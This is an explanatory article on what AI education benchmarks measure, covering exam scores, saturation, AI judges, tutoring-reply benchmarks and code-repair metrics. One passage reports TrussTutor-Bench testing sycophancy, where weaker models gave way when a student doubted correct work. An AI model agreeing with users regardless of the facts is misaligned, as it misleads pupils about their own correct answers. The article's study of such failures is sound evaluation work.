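# What AI benchmarks for education measure and miss: question answering, adaptive feedback and collaborative learning

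## What education benchmarks test and what teaching involves

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write text by training on huge amounts of it. Students use them as tutors, and teachers use them to mark work and draft lessons. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey of research on such tutors by Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), reports that Khanmigo, the tutoring chatbot of the nonprofit Khan Academy, already reaches millions of students. Researchers and developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The best-known benchmarks measure how often a model answers questions correctly, but it is unclear how much that reveals about how well it teaches.

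Suppose a pupil adds 1/2 and 1/3 by adding the numerators and then the denominators, and writes 2/5 instead of 5/6. Jones's *What are the common mistakes when adding fractions?* reports that this error was common in trials by NFER, an English educational research body, where only 54% of Year 6 pupils (aged 10 and 11) could add two fractions with different denominators. A model that answers 5/6 can add fractions, but it may not be able to help this pupil. Most of the argument about education benchmarks concerns the difference between these two abilities.

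### How a benchmark works

Each task in a benchmark is called an item. In the simplest design, an item pairs a question with a reference answer, and a metric turns the model's replies into a number. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the parts of a benchmark with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives a reply the point only if its answer agrees with the reference. Exact matching takes little effort and requires no subjective judgement, which helps to explain why 81.3% of the 445 benchmarks in the review use it at least in part.

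Replies can't be marked against a single correct answer when there are many good ones, such as the many ways to explain why 2/5 is wrong. For open-ended work, benchmark designers write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "points out the mistake" or "does not give the answer away". Human raters are slow and expensive, so a second language model, called an AI judge, often applies the rubric and awards the marks. AI judges have known biases. They tend to favour longer replies, replies shown in a particular position and their own replies, according to *Elmes* (2026), a project that generates rubrics for teaching tasks.

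AI judges vary greatly in reliability, so a judge's scores can be trusted only as far as it has been shown to agree with human raters. For *ELBench*, a benchmark for models used in education, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared five candidate judges with human experts and kept the one that agreed best, at 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another judge model, Prometheus2, did far worse at marking tutors' replies to pupils' mistakes. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) reports that its marks correlated poorly with human ones, and often negatively, so on some criteria it gave higher marks to replies that people marked down.

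Benchmarks also wear out. Several leading models now score above 90 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, and the published results for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 omit it, as *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) observes (with the caution that a company can have other reasons for leaving a test out). This is saturation: the leading models sit so close together near the top that the benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into an index. They take the best score $s_1$, the fifth-best score $s_5$ and the number of items $n$, and compare the gap between the scores with the error to expect from a finite test:

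$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right), \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

An index near 1 means that the gap between the best and fifth-best models cannot be distinguished from noise. For example, if the best model scores 93% and the fifth-best 91% on a hypothetical test of 10,000 items, the standard error is 3.8 points, the gap is about half of that, and the index is 0.76. An index of 0.7 or higher counts as high saturation, which 29 of the 60 benchmarks in the study reached.

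That count depends heavily on the square root of $n$ in the formula, which the researchers chose to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. With plain $n$, the same two-point gap would be five standard errors wide and the index would fall to practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues tried this on their data, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band. The index is therefore more reliable for comparing how saturated benchmarks are than for counting how many are saturated. Saturation also isn't always a defect. If every leading model can add fractions, a fractions test on which they all score near the top is accurate, though it won't help a school choose between them.

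High scores can also come from contamination, the leak of test items into training data. A model trained on a question may be recalling the answer. In *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*, Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) list the resulting inflated scores among the main problems of the 283 benchmarks they reviewed. Keeping the items secret is the natural defence. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks no less saturated than public ones, but they had only four private benchmarks to compare, and saturation is different from leakage.

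A benchmark with fresh items, a sound metric and plenty of room for scores to improve can still mislead if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. Construct validity, a term borrowed from psychological testing, refers to whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues define it as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the phenomenon, so it depends on the claim. Scores on a well-made set of fraction problems could be strong evidence that a model can do arithmetic but very weak evidence that it can teach arithmetic.

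### What teaching involves besides the answer

Exams for human teachers have had the same problem. *Those Who Understand* (Shulman, 1986) describes the California examination for elementary school teachers of March 1875, a day-long paper that gave 50 of its 1,000 points to the theory and practice of teaching and nearly all the rest to subject matter. By the 1980s, states were instead using checklists on planning and classroom management that hardly mentioned the subject. Shulman thought both approaches missed pedagogical content knowledge, his term for knowledge of a subject in the form that teaching it requires. It includes the explanations and examples that make a topic understandable, pupils' common misconceptions, and ways of dealing with them. He proposed an exam that could distinguish a biology teacher from someone who had only majored in biology, with questions on how preadolescents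 are likely to misunderstand photosynthesis. In the fractions example, content knowledge is enough to give the answer 5/6, but recognising how the pupil got 2/5 takes pedagogical content knowledge. So does seeing that a good way to make the pupil doubt 2/5 is to point out that it is smaller than the 1/2 they started with.

A tutor who knows what would help must still decide how much help to give and for how long. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, introduced the word scaffolding for what a tutor did to help a child build a wooden pyramid puzzle that was too hard for the child alone. People have since applied the term to almost any kind of support, and Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, tried to restore its original sense. In Pea's account, the tutor diagnoses what the learner can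 do, fits the help to that, and withdraws it as the learner improves. This withdrawal, or fading, is essential. If the support never fades, the person and the tool are doing the job together, which Pea would call distributed intelligence. An example is a pupil who adds fractions correctly only while a chatbot prompts every step.

Much of a tutor's help takes the form of feedback. Shute (2008), in *Focus on Formative Feedback*, defines formative feedback as information given to learners to change their thinking or behaviour and so improve their learning. It can be a simple "wrong", an explanation of the right answer, a hint or a worked example, and it can be immediate or delayed (Shute, 2007, an earlier version of the same review). Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, pooled 435 studies and found that feedback raised achievement by an average of 0.48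 standard deviations. But the results varied widely, and the effect depended heavily on what information the feedback contained. An older meta-analysis of 131 studies by Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback did harm in a third of them, according to *Teacher Feedback Practices, Student Feedback Motivation, and Feedback Behavior*. Whether a tutor gives feedback is therefore a poor criterion for scoring it.

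Good feedback also depends on the learner state, meaning what the pupil knows, misunderstands, wants and feels at that moment. One pupil may write 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3 because they are adapting the rule for multiplying fractions, adding the numerators and denominators instead of multiplying them. Another may be thinking of quiz marks, where one out of two and then one out of three does make two out of five. The two pupils need different replies even though they wrote the same answer. Feedback that changes with the learner state as well as the question is called adaptive feedback.

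### One wrong sum in four kinds of test

An exam benchmark would give the model 1/2 + 1/3 and score its output by whether it exactly matches the reference answer, 5/6. The test involves no pupil, so the score doesn't depend on whether the model can predict that children sometimes answer 2/5 because they add the numerators and the denominators separately.

In a test of a single tutor reply, the model sees a conversation that ends with a pupil's mistake, such as 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, and writes what the tutor should say next. The BEA 2025 Shared Task, a research competition, set four dimensions for marking such replies: whether the reply identifies the mistake, whether it locates it, whether it gives guidance, and whether the pupil can act on it. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same dimensions for its automatic scorer.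 "Not quite, it's 5/6" identifies the mistake but gives away the answer. "You added the bottoms as well as the tops. Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2?" does well on all four. Some tests supply more context. In KMP-Bench, the benchmark in *From Solver to Tutor* (2026), the evaluator sees the tutor's instructions, a profile of the student, the dialogue so far and a model reply for comparison.

Benchmarks that score replies to pupils are much closer to teaching than exam questions are. But they stop before the pupil answers, so they score only whether a reply looks likely to help.

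Suppose a student tells a tutor that 2/5 is more than 1/2 because 5 is bigger than 2. The answer reveals a deeper misunderstanding of fractions, and if the tutor presses on to common denominators, the student won't follow. Only a test of a whole conversation can catch this mistake. In ELBench's tutoring task, a model spends several turns tutoring a student simulated by a second language model, and an AI judge scores the transcript. Jiang and colleagues point out that pacing, the response to a wrong step and the patience to hold back the answer show up only across turns. The same is true of fading (gradually withdrawing help) and uptake (how far the student acts on the help). A thorough test would end with a new sum, such as 1/4 + 2/3, for the student to do unaided. The simulated student is the weak point of this method. Adak and colleagues warn that a simulator can sound realistic and still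 react to teaching in unrealistic ways, and they hold that claims about learning need evidence from real learners.

Suppose the pupil is working with two others. The second has written 5/6 using a memorised rule but can't say why it works, and the third hasn't spoken. A clear explanation to the first pupil could earn full marks as a single reply, but here it might end a discussion from which all three would have learned. Scoring only the tutor's wording would miss nearly all of what a test of group work needs to measure. Such a test would have to give the tutor credit for getting the second pupil to justify 5/6, for drawing in the third, and sometimes for keeping quiet. It would also need to record who contributed what and check afterwards what each pupil could do alone.

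### The complaint

In *EduBench*, a benchmark of nine educational scenarios published in May 2025, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue that existing tests have limited application to education because their scenarios are narrow, "typically single-subject and fact-based Q&A", and that they overlook authentic contexts "like adaptive feedback and collaborative learning". Later work on education benchmarks makes similar points, but this criticism combines three claims that could be true or false separately.

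One criticism of education benchmarks is that they cover too few scenarios. A scenario is a type of educational situation, defined by who is involved, what they want and what counts as a good response. Scenario coverage is different from subject coverage. Xu and colleagues mention SuperGPQA, an exam benchmark covering 285 fields, so the description "single-subject" fits most individual items but not every benchmark they considered. All 285 fields still belong to one scenario, a candidate sitting an exam.

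Another claim is that the benchmarks test factual recall instead of teaching. This describes the general exam suites well, but among benchmarks made specifically for education, *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) found less work on content knowledge than on teaching. The dispute then depends on whether correct answers predict good teaching, since an exam could stand in for a direct test of teaching if they did.

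The remaining claim is that benchmarks leave out interaction, both with one learner and among several. Adding scenarios alone would not fix this, since a benchmark could cover fifty situations and stop after one reply in each. Research on tutoring systems shows a related gap. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 77 evaluated teaching quality in some way, but the tutor used an estimate of the learner's state to choose its next step in only 14.

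Few exam benchmarks were designed to test teaching. GSM8K tests mathematical reasoning, so its failure to detect good tutoring is not a flaw. But AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Concluding that a high-scoring model would make a good tutor takes a further inference, which the tests were never meant to support. ELBench uses exam questions more defensibly, as a baseline check, on the grounds that a model that cannot reason through a problem cannot teach it. On that reasoning, a high score on fractions removes one reason to reject a model as a tutor, but it does not show that the model can help a pupil who gets a fraction wrong.

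## Question-answering and exam benchmarks, and whether knowing a subject predicts teaching it

AI companies usually publish exam scores when they release a model, so a school choosing one for tutoring will often see those scores first. Most come from multiple-choice tests that differ mainly in the source and difficulty of their questions.

### How the exams work

MMLU has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Students collected them by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination, according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). The model picks one of four options and its score is the percentage it gets right, so random guessing scores about 25%. The paper estimates that experts would score about 89.8%. That figure uses the 95th percentile of human test-takers where exam results were available, and an educated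 guess where they weren't.

When models began to do well on MMLU, researchers wrote harder exams. MMLU-Pro has over 12,000 questions in 14 domains, puts more weight on reasoning and offers ten options per question, which lowers the score from guessing to about 10%. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 questions in GPQA, and that skilled non-experts got only 34% right. Many testers use only GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that expert validators answered correctly but at most one in three non-experts did. SuperGPQA covers 285 fields.

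Chinese researchers have built similar exams. C-Eval covers subjects from middle school to professional level, and *E-EVAL* (Hou, Ao and colleagues, 2024) covers primary to high school with 4,351 four-option questions. *E-EVAL* uses questions from local homework and mock papers, and avoids the national college entrance exam, to reduce the risk that models had already seen the questions. It also keeps the answers to its test set private.

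One E-Eval item asks how many proper subsets the set {0, 1, 2} has, and offers 7, 8, 9 and 6. The answer is 7, because a proper subset is any subset other than the whole set, and the empty set counts. Hou and colleagues print a model's worked answer to illustrate their prompt. The model defines proper subsets as all subsets except the whole set and the empty set, but then counts the empty set, lists the whole set too, and picks 7. A script extracts only the chosen option, so the answer is marked correct. A pupil who learned the definition from this explanation would answer 6, which is wrong.

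Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *K-12EduBench*, tried to measure more than the final answer. They gave 23 models 3,259 school exam questions in nine subjects and calculated three scores. The knowledge score uses item response theory, a statistical method from human testing that estimates the ability of each candidate and the properties of each question together. The probability that a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly is

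$$P = \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta)}}$$

where $\beta$ is the question's difficulty, $\alpha$ is how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones, and $\gamma$ is the chance of guessing right. If $\gamma$ is 0.25 and the model's ability equals the difficulty, the model has a 62.5% chance. The method gives more credit for hard, discriminating questions than a plain percentage does. In practice it changed little: the knowledge score correlated with raw accuracy at about 0.94 or higher in eight of the nine subjects. Twenty-three models are also very few candidates from which to estimate three properties of every question.

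The other two scores are more relevant to teaching. For one, an AI judge marks each worked solution for effective steps, factual accuracy, relevance and coherence, so the muddled explanation of proper subsets would lose marks. On a sample of 90 questions, the judge's marks correlated at 0.84 with those of graduate students in educational technology. For the other, the model classifies each question by the kind of thinking it is meant to exercise, using the revised Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale from remembering to creating that teachers use to plan lessons.

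Models that scored higher on knowledge also tended to write better worked solutions, with correlations from 0.65 to 0.88 depending on the subject. But DeepSeek-R1 ranked 4th of the 23 models on knowledge and 21st on recognising a question's purpose, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 18th on knowledge and 1st on purpose. Ye and colleagues were only asking models to label questions, but even this small step from answering towards teaching changed the ranking.

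### Where leading models stand in 2026

Vals AI no longer adds new models to its public leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond* (2026), because the benchmark is saturated. In the leaderboard's table of 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is first with 95.45% and Gemini 3.7 Flash is fifth with 93.94%, a difference of three questions out of 198. Those scores give a value of 0.97 on Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index. Even with $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$ in the formula, the gap is only two-thirds of a standard error. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 96.3% on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

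Artificial Analysis compares these scores with 65% for PhD experts and 34% for skilled non-experts. Those human figures are probably for the full set of 448 questions. The Diamond subset includes only questions that the expert validators got right, so 65% would be a strangely low expert score on it.

MMLU has little left to measure either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) places leading models at or above the human level on it. In E-Eval's published results, from January 2024, Alibaba's Qwen-72B-Chat already averaged 88.8%, so that test probably has little room left for improvement too. K-12EduBench's headline score doesn't show how much of the exam remains unsolved. The leading model's 81.67 is an average across three abilities, and Ye and colleagues rescaled the scores for each so that the best model gets 95 and the worst gets 5. The average therefore shows only how a model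 compares with the others among the 23 tested.

Faulty questions also make the last few points of an exam score less meaningful. Stanford HAI reports invalid-question rates from 2% on MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. However, the axis of the accompanying chart is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If so, the 42% refers to 21 of those 50 questions, not to 42% of the whole benchmark.

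### An exam about teaching

One alternative to testing subject knowledge is an exam about teaching. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, built one from the tests that Chile's education ministry uses to decide teachers' career progression. They extracted 9,978 multiple-choice questions from 192 test papers, translated them from Spanish with GPT-4o-mini, and had an education expert remove questions that were unclear, specific to Chile or purely about subject content. The resulting Pedagogy Benchmark has 920 general questions, 899 of which count towards the score, and a separate set of 223 on special educational needs.

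Some of the questions require judgement. In one, a preschool team wants evidence that children can communicate the properties of natural things, such as texture. The options include a girl who collects different leaves in a basket and a girl who rubs seeds in her hands and says "Prickly". The second girl is the right answer because she communicates a texture, while the first only collects leaves. Other questions, such as one on Bowlby's theory of attachment, are closer to recall.

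The 97 models in the paper scored from 28%, barely above chance, to 89% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second-place model was less than a point behind, a difference that Lelièvre and colleagues warn may mean nothing. The best score available at a price of $0.10 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process) rose from 50% in April 2024 to 82% in June 2025. Newer models can improve on Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by at most 11 points.

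Lelièvre and colleagues estimate that Chilean teachers would score about 50%, but the estimate is too rough to show that models know far more about teaching than teachers do. Results for individual questions don't exist, so they gave each question the average score of the whole exam paper it came from. They also ran 36 models on a draft of the benchmark, found that nearly all of them failed the same 10% or so of the questions, and removed those questions after finding flaws such as ambiguous options. This is sensible quality control, but it could also remove questions that models fail because they share a wrong idea about teaching.

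A right answer on this benchmark shows that a model can recognise the best of four prewritten options. The prompt limits the model's reply to a single letter. As Lelièvre and colleagues point out, picking the best strategy from a list is different from carrying it out turn by turn with a student.

It is also unclear how much of the score reflects teaching knowledge in particular. The general and special-needs scores correlate at 0.94, and the paper did not check for a correlation with exams such as MMLU or GPQA. Sixteen of its models also appear in Vals AI's table for GPQA, which tests graduate physics, chemistry and biology, and their scores on the two tests correlate at about 0.9. The matching is imperfect, since model versions sometimes differ, and a sample that runs from GPT-3.5 to o3 will produce high correlations between almost any two exams. Still, the Pedagogy Benchmark seems to measure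 general exam ability to a large extent.

### From right answers to good teaching

Someone who picks a tutor by its exam score is relying on a chain of assumptions:

1. A high score shows that the model understands the subject.
2. The model can still use that understanding when a pupil's mistaken work is in front of it.
3. It knows what kind of reply would help the pupil.
4. It gives that kind of reply.
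5. The reply leads the pupil to learn.

It is safest to assume that the leading models understand the subject. The proper-subsets answer shows that a model can pick the right letter while holding a wrong idea, but it is hard to explain a score of 95% on GPQA Diamond by lucky guesses. The Pedagogy Benchmark tries to test whether models know what would help a pupil, with the limits just described. Showing that pupils learn requires evidence from real pupils, which none of the exams collect. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tests the remaining two abilities, handling mistaken work and choosing a reply, on the same models it tests on problem solving.

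The benchmark has seven tasks, most of them built on GSM8K problems. In the two tasks on mathematics, the model solves a problem and breaks it into guiding questions. In the three on the pupil's work, it decides whether a solution is correct, finds the first wrong step, and works out the right answer after a conversation in which the pupil has given a wrong one. In the last two, it writes the tutor's next reply, once with a simple prompt to respond as an experienced and caring maths teacher, and once with detailed instructions to nudge, ask guiding questions and avoid overloading the pupil.

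To score these replies, Macina and colleagues trained a small reward model, a network that gives each reply a number for quality. It learned from pairs of replies to the same conversation by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

Here $r(x, y)$ is the score for reply $y$ in conversation $x$, $y_c$ is the better reply of the pair, and $y_r$ is the worse one. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $m$ is an optional margin for pairs that differ a lot in quality. The loss shrinks as the better reply's score rises above the worse one's. A reply counted as better if it had more of the desired features, such as a question that probes the pupil's understanding. Giving away part of the solution counted against it.

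The researchers checked the reward model on 482 examples from real online tutoring, in which an expert teacher had rewritten a novice's reply. It scored the expert's version higher 84% of the time. General-purpose language models used as judges stayed below 70%, and existing reward models for chat were only slightly better than chance, so a good tutoring reply evidently differs from a good chat reply. But the novices tended to give the answer away, while the experts tended to ask or hint, so a model that only scored questions above answers could also do well on this check. The scaffolding score is best understood as measuring whether a model holds back the answer and prompts the pupil to think, which is one important part of tutoring.

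The table gives four of the scores for all eight models. The two scaffolding columns show how often the reward model scored each model's reply higher than a human teacher's.

| Model | Solves the problem | Solves it after a pupil's wrong answer | Scaffolding, simple prompt | Scaffolding, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
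| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| ScienceTutor 7B | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| SocraticLM 7B | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The assumption about mistaken work fails badly here. Llama 3.1 70B solved 91% of the problems on its own but only 19% when the conversation contained a pupil's wrong answer. Most of the models were also poor at judging whether a pupil's solution was correct. Half the solutions contained a mistake, so a model that always reported one would score 0.67 on the usual version of F1, a metric that combines missed mistakes and false alarms. Only two of the eight models scored higher.

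Macina and colleagues conclude that subject expertise and teaching ability "appear to form a trade-off". The best evidence for this is a comparison between Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in mathematical reasoning, and SocraticLM, a version of it further trained for tutoring. The extra training raised the scaffolding score from 0.06 to 0.39 but lowered the problem-solving score from 0.88 to 0.73.

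The rest of the table doesn't support a general trade-off. Across the eight models, the correlation between problem solving and scaffolding with the simple prompt is about −0.06, so neither score is much use for predicting the other. The three Llama models have nearly identical scaffolding scores, although the largest solves about 50% more problems than the smallest. LearnLM, which Google trained for teaching, is the best solver in the table and ties for the best scaffolding score with the simple prompt. The effect of instructions also doesn't fit well with a trade-off. When the prompt described good tutoring, the scaffolding score of GPT-4o (GPT-4o-mini, according to the paper's list of models) rose from 0.50 to 0.82, so a strong solver had the highest scaffolding score of any model. Its low first score therefore reflected its default behaviour more than its ability.

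In these models, skill at solving problems did not predict skill at scaffolding, so exam scores can't be used to infer how well a model teaches. This doesn't mean that a developer must give up one skill to get the other.

### What exams are good for

Subject knowledge still matters in a tutor, because its mistakes can harm pupils, who are badly placed to notice them. SocraticLM learned to ask more questions, but its score for deciding whether a pupil's solution was correct fell to 0.05, from 0.43 for the model it came from. A tutor that cannot tell right work from wrong could, through its questions, talk a pupil out of a correct answer.

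*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, 2026) tested this kind of reliability directly in engineering. Thirteen models had to solve problems about trusses (frameworks of bars, as in a bridge), find errors in student solutions, and avoid sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. The leading models did all three nearly perfectly, but the others were far less reliable, particularly when a student doubted work that was correct.

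Exams are also cheaper and more repeatable than tests of teaching. When Lelièvre and colleagues ran eight models through the Pedagogy Benchmark twenty times, the standard deviation of each model's accuracy was at most 0.43 percentage points. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own GPQA tests, found that most developers' reported scores closely matched its results. A full run of GPQA Diamond on the top model costs less than $20 at the prices and token counts in Vals AI's table. By comparison, one of the evaluations by Google's LearnLM team needed 228 experts to produce 10,192 assessments of 2,360 conversations, and testing a new model would require another round of expert assessment.

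All this supports using exams as a baseline check, as ELBench does, but the exam should match the level at which the model will teach. Hou and colleagues found that most of the Chinese models they tested did no better on primary school questions than on middle school ones, so a high score on harder material didn't guarantee one on easier material. Those models date from early 2024, and newer ones may not have this problem, but a primary school choosing a maths tutor will still learn more from scores on primary school maths than from scores on graduate-level science.

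### Whether the trade-off still holds

The models in MathTutorBench date from 2024, and general-purpose models have since done well on several tests of teaching. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, Google's LearnLM team had 189 educators play learners in conversations with pairs of models, without knowing which was which. Another 206 experts then judged which model had better supported the learner. Excluding ties, they preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, in 73.2% of its match-ups. Google was comparing its own model with its competitors', but the Gemini model also led the Pedagogy Benchmark, where it beat Google's older teaching model, LearnLM 1.5 Pro, by 11 points.

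Language teaching shows a similar pattern. *How capable is AI in language education?* (Edgell, Pattis and Knight, 2026) describes L2-Bench, a set of 1,000 language-teaching tasks, and compares nine models on it. Oxford University Press, which publishes the benchmark, reports that the top models give human-level responses on many of the tasks, but advises caution with learners who need more support. This suggests that expertise doesn't trade off against teaching ability, since the strongest general models would then do poorly on these tasks.

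Models that know a subject well can still teach it poorly. In *From Solver to Tutor* (March 2026), leading models excelled at tasks with checkable answers but struggled to apply teaching principles in conversation. *TeachBench* (2026), which has models teach a student model the topics behind Chinese college entrance exam questions, also found that teaching ability is distinct from problem-solving ability. Models taught mathematics, history and politics better than physics and chemistry, where students have to apply what they know to complicated problems.

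Models with similar overall quality can also behave very differently. *Evaluating and Improving Pedagogical Fit in LLM-Based AI Tutors* (2026) scored four models on a computing course. Overall scores ranged from 0.557 to 0.638, but ChatGPT scored 0.492 for scaffolding and Gemini scored 0.087. The study used only 30 replies per model and one standard prompt, so the result may reflect default behaviour, as GPT-4o's low score in MathTutorBench did. Pupils who use a chatbot without special instructions will still encounter that default behaviour.

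The widest gap between exam results and classroom tasks is in marking. On Vals AI's *SAGE* (2026), a test of grading handwritten maths work, the best model in October 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 56.10%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.56%, compared with 95.20% on GPQA Diamond. The two benchmarks' percentages aren't on the same scale, and messy handwriting adds a difficulty unrelated to teaching. Rankings are a better comparison, and 24 models scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on GPQA Diamond.

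The best models in 2026 have both more knowledge and better teaching scores than the models of 2024, and the two have probably risen together over that whole range, so it is wrong to describe them as a trade-off. The exams fail at the narrower task of choosing among good models. When the top five differ by three questions out of 198, their exam scores are almost no help in telling them apart, including in judging which of them teaches best.

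Specialisation still seems to make smaller models worse tutors, which matters because schools may prefer these models for being cheap and able to run on local machines. *CSTutorBench* (2026) tested 11 models as tutors for children learning to program with visual blocks. Qwen3-coder, a model specialised for writing code, has 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and scored 52%. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters scored 77%. The exact gap is uncertain because the benchmark has only 17 questions, and automatic and human marking disagreed most on the DeepSeek model. But the result suggests that a model built to write code is not necessarily the natural choice for teaching children to program.

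## Benchmarks for programming education

A computer can run a program and check whether it works, so programming looks like an easy subject in which to test teaching. Suppose a beginner has to write a Python function that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, and submits this:

```python
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        s = s + i
    return s
```

The call `total(4)` should return 10 but returns 6, because `range(1, n)` stops just before n. A language model could write a correct function of its own, repair the student's function, or help the student repair it. These are three different abilities, and running the resulting code measures the first two much better than the third.

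### Scoring programs by running them

HumanEval, a widely used test of code writing, has 164 Python tasks with test cases, according to *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024). A program counts as correct only if it passes every test. A model may write a different program each time, so testers often collect several attempts and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. The usual formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). If a model makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them pass, then

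$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts, picked at random from the $n$, all fail. Suppose 3 of 10 attempts pass. For $k=1$, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For $k=5$, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. A simpler method would treat 0.30 as the true success rate and calculate 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, but the 2021 paper shows that this method consistently underestimates pass@k.

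The right value of $k$ depends on the use. Software with access to the tests can generate five repairs and discard the ones that fail, so pass@5 is a fair measure of it. A student who asks for a hint gets one reply, and no test can filter out bad hints first, so pass@1 is more appropriate.

Code writing is no longer a very informative test of models for beginners' courses. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026) cites several studies in which models solved nearly all the standard exercises from the first two university programming courses. Repairing students' programs is harder, especially when they contain logical errors, which produce wrong results without an error message. In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026), ten models were worse at repairing logical errors than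 syntax or type errors.

### Why a repair should change little

A model could repair `total` by replacing its whole body with `return n * (n + 1) // 2`. This passes every test, but it deletes the loop the student was practising. The smallest repair changes `range(1, n)` to `range(1, n + 1)`.

In *Benchmarking Educational Program Repair*, Koutcheme, Dainese and colleagues (2024) scored repairs for closeness to the student's program as well as for correctness. They assumed, without testing it, that students find feedback easier to understand when it is based on a repair close to their own code. Each model wrote ten repairs per program. The researchers measured correctness with pass@k and closeness with a new metric, rouge@k, which uses ROUGE, a measure of text overlap, to compare each repair with the student's original. Repairs that fail the tests score zero on rouge@k.

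Real beginners wrote the programs. Of these, 1,305 came from FalconCode, a public collection of coursework, and 1,238 from the National University of Singapore. The researchers had trained the five models, which had between 164 million and 3 billion parameters, on earlier FalconCode repairs. On its first attempt, the largest model, StarCoder 3B, repaired 19% of programs from the easier FalconCode assignments, 15% from the harder ones and 12% from Singapore. With ten attempts it repaired between 36% and 38% of each set, though all these scores are now only of historical interest.

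Because failed repairs score zero, a low rouge@1 can mean either that a model rarely repairs programs or that it rewrites them too heavily. Dividing rouge@1 by pass@1 gives the average overlap for working repairs alone. On the Singapore programs, this was 0.64 for the largest StarCoder model and 0.86 for the smallest, although the smallest had a much lower rouge@1. The smallest model may have repaired only programs that needed tiny changes, but its working repairs stayed closer to the students' code, which rouge@1 alone doesn't show.

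Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, separated the two. They inserted one or two small bugs into each of 400 correct Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair in advance. They measured the share of code tokens (names, numbers and symbols) that a model changed, and subtracted the share that the smallest repair changes. For `total`, the smallest repair adds two tokens and changes about 0.09 of the code. The one-line formula changes about 0.90, so its excess is 0.81.

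Strong models often changed far more code than they needed to. GPT-5.5, with high reasoning, repaired 82% of the functions, but its average excess was over four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. One function had an off-by-one bug much like the student's. A one-line change passed all five tests, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of working repairs by 2.3 percentage points. Much of the over-editing is therefore default behaviour that instructions can change. Better instructions also improved the low scaffolding scores in MathTutorBench.

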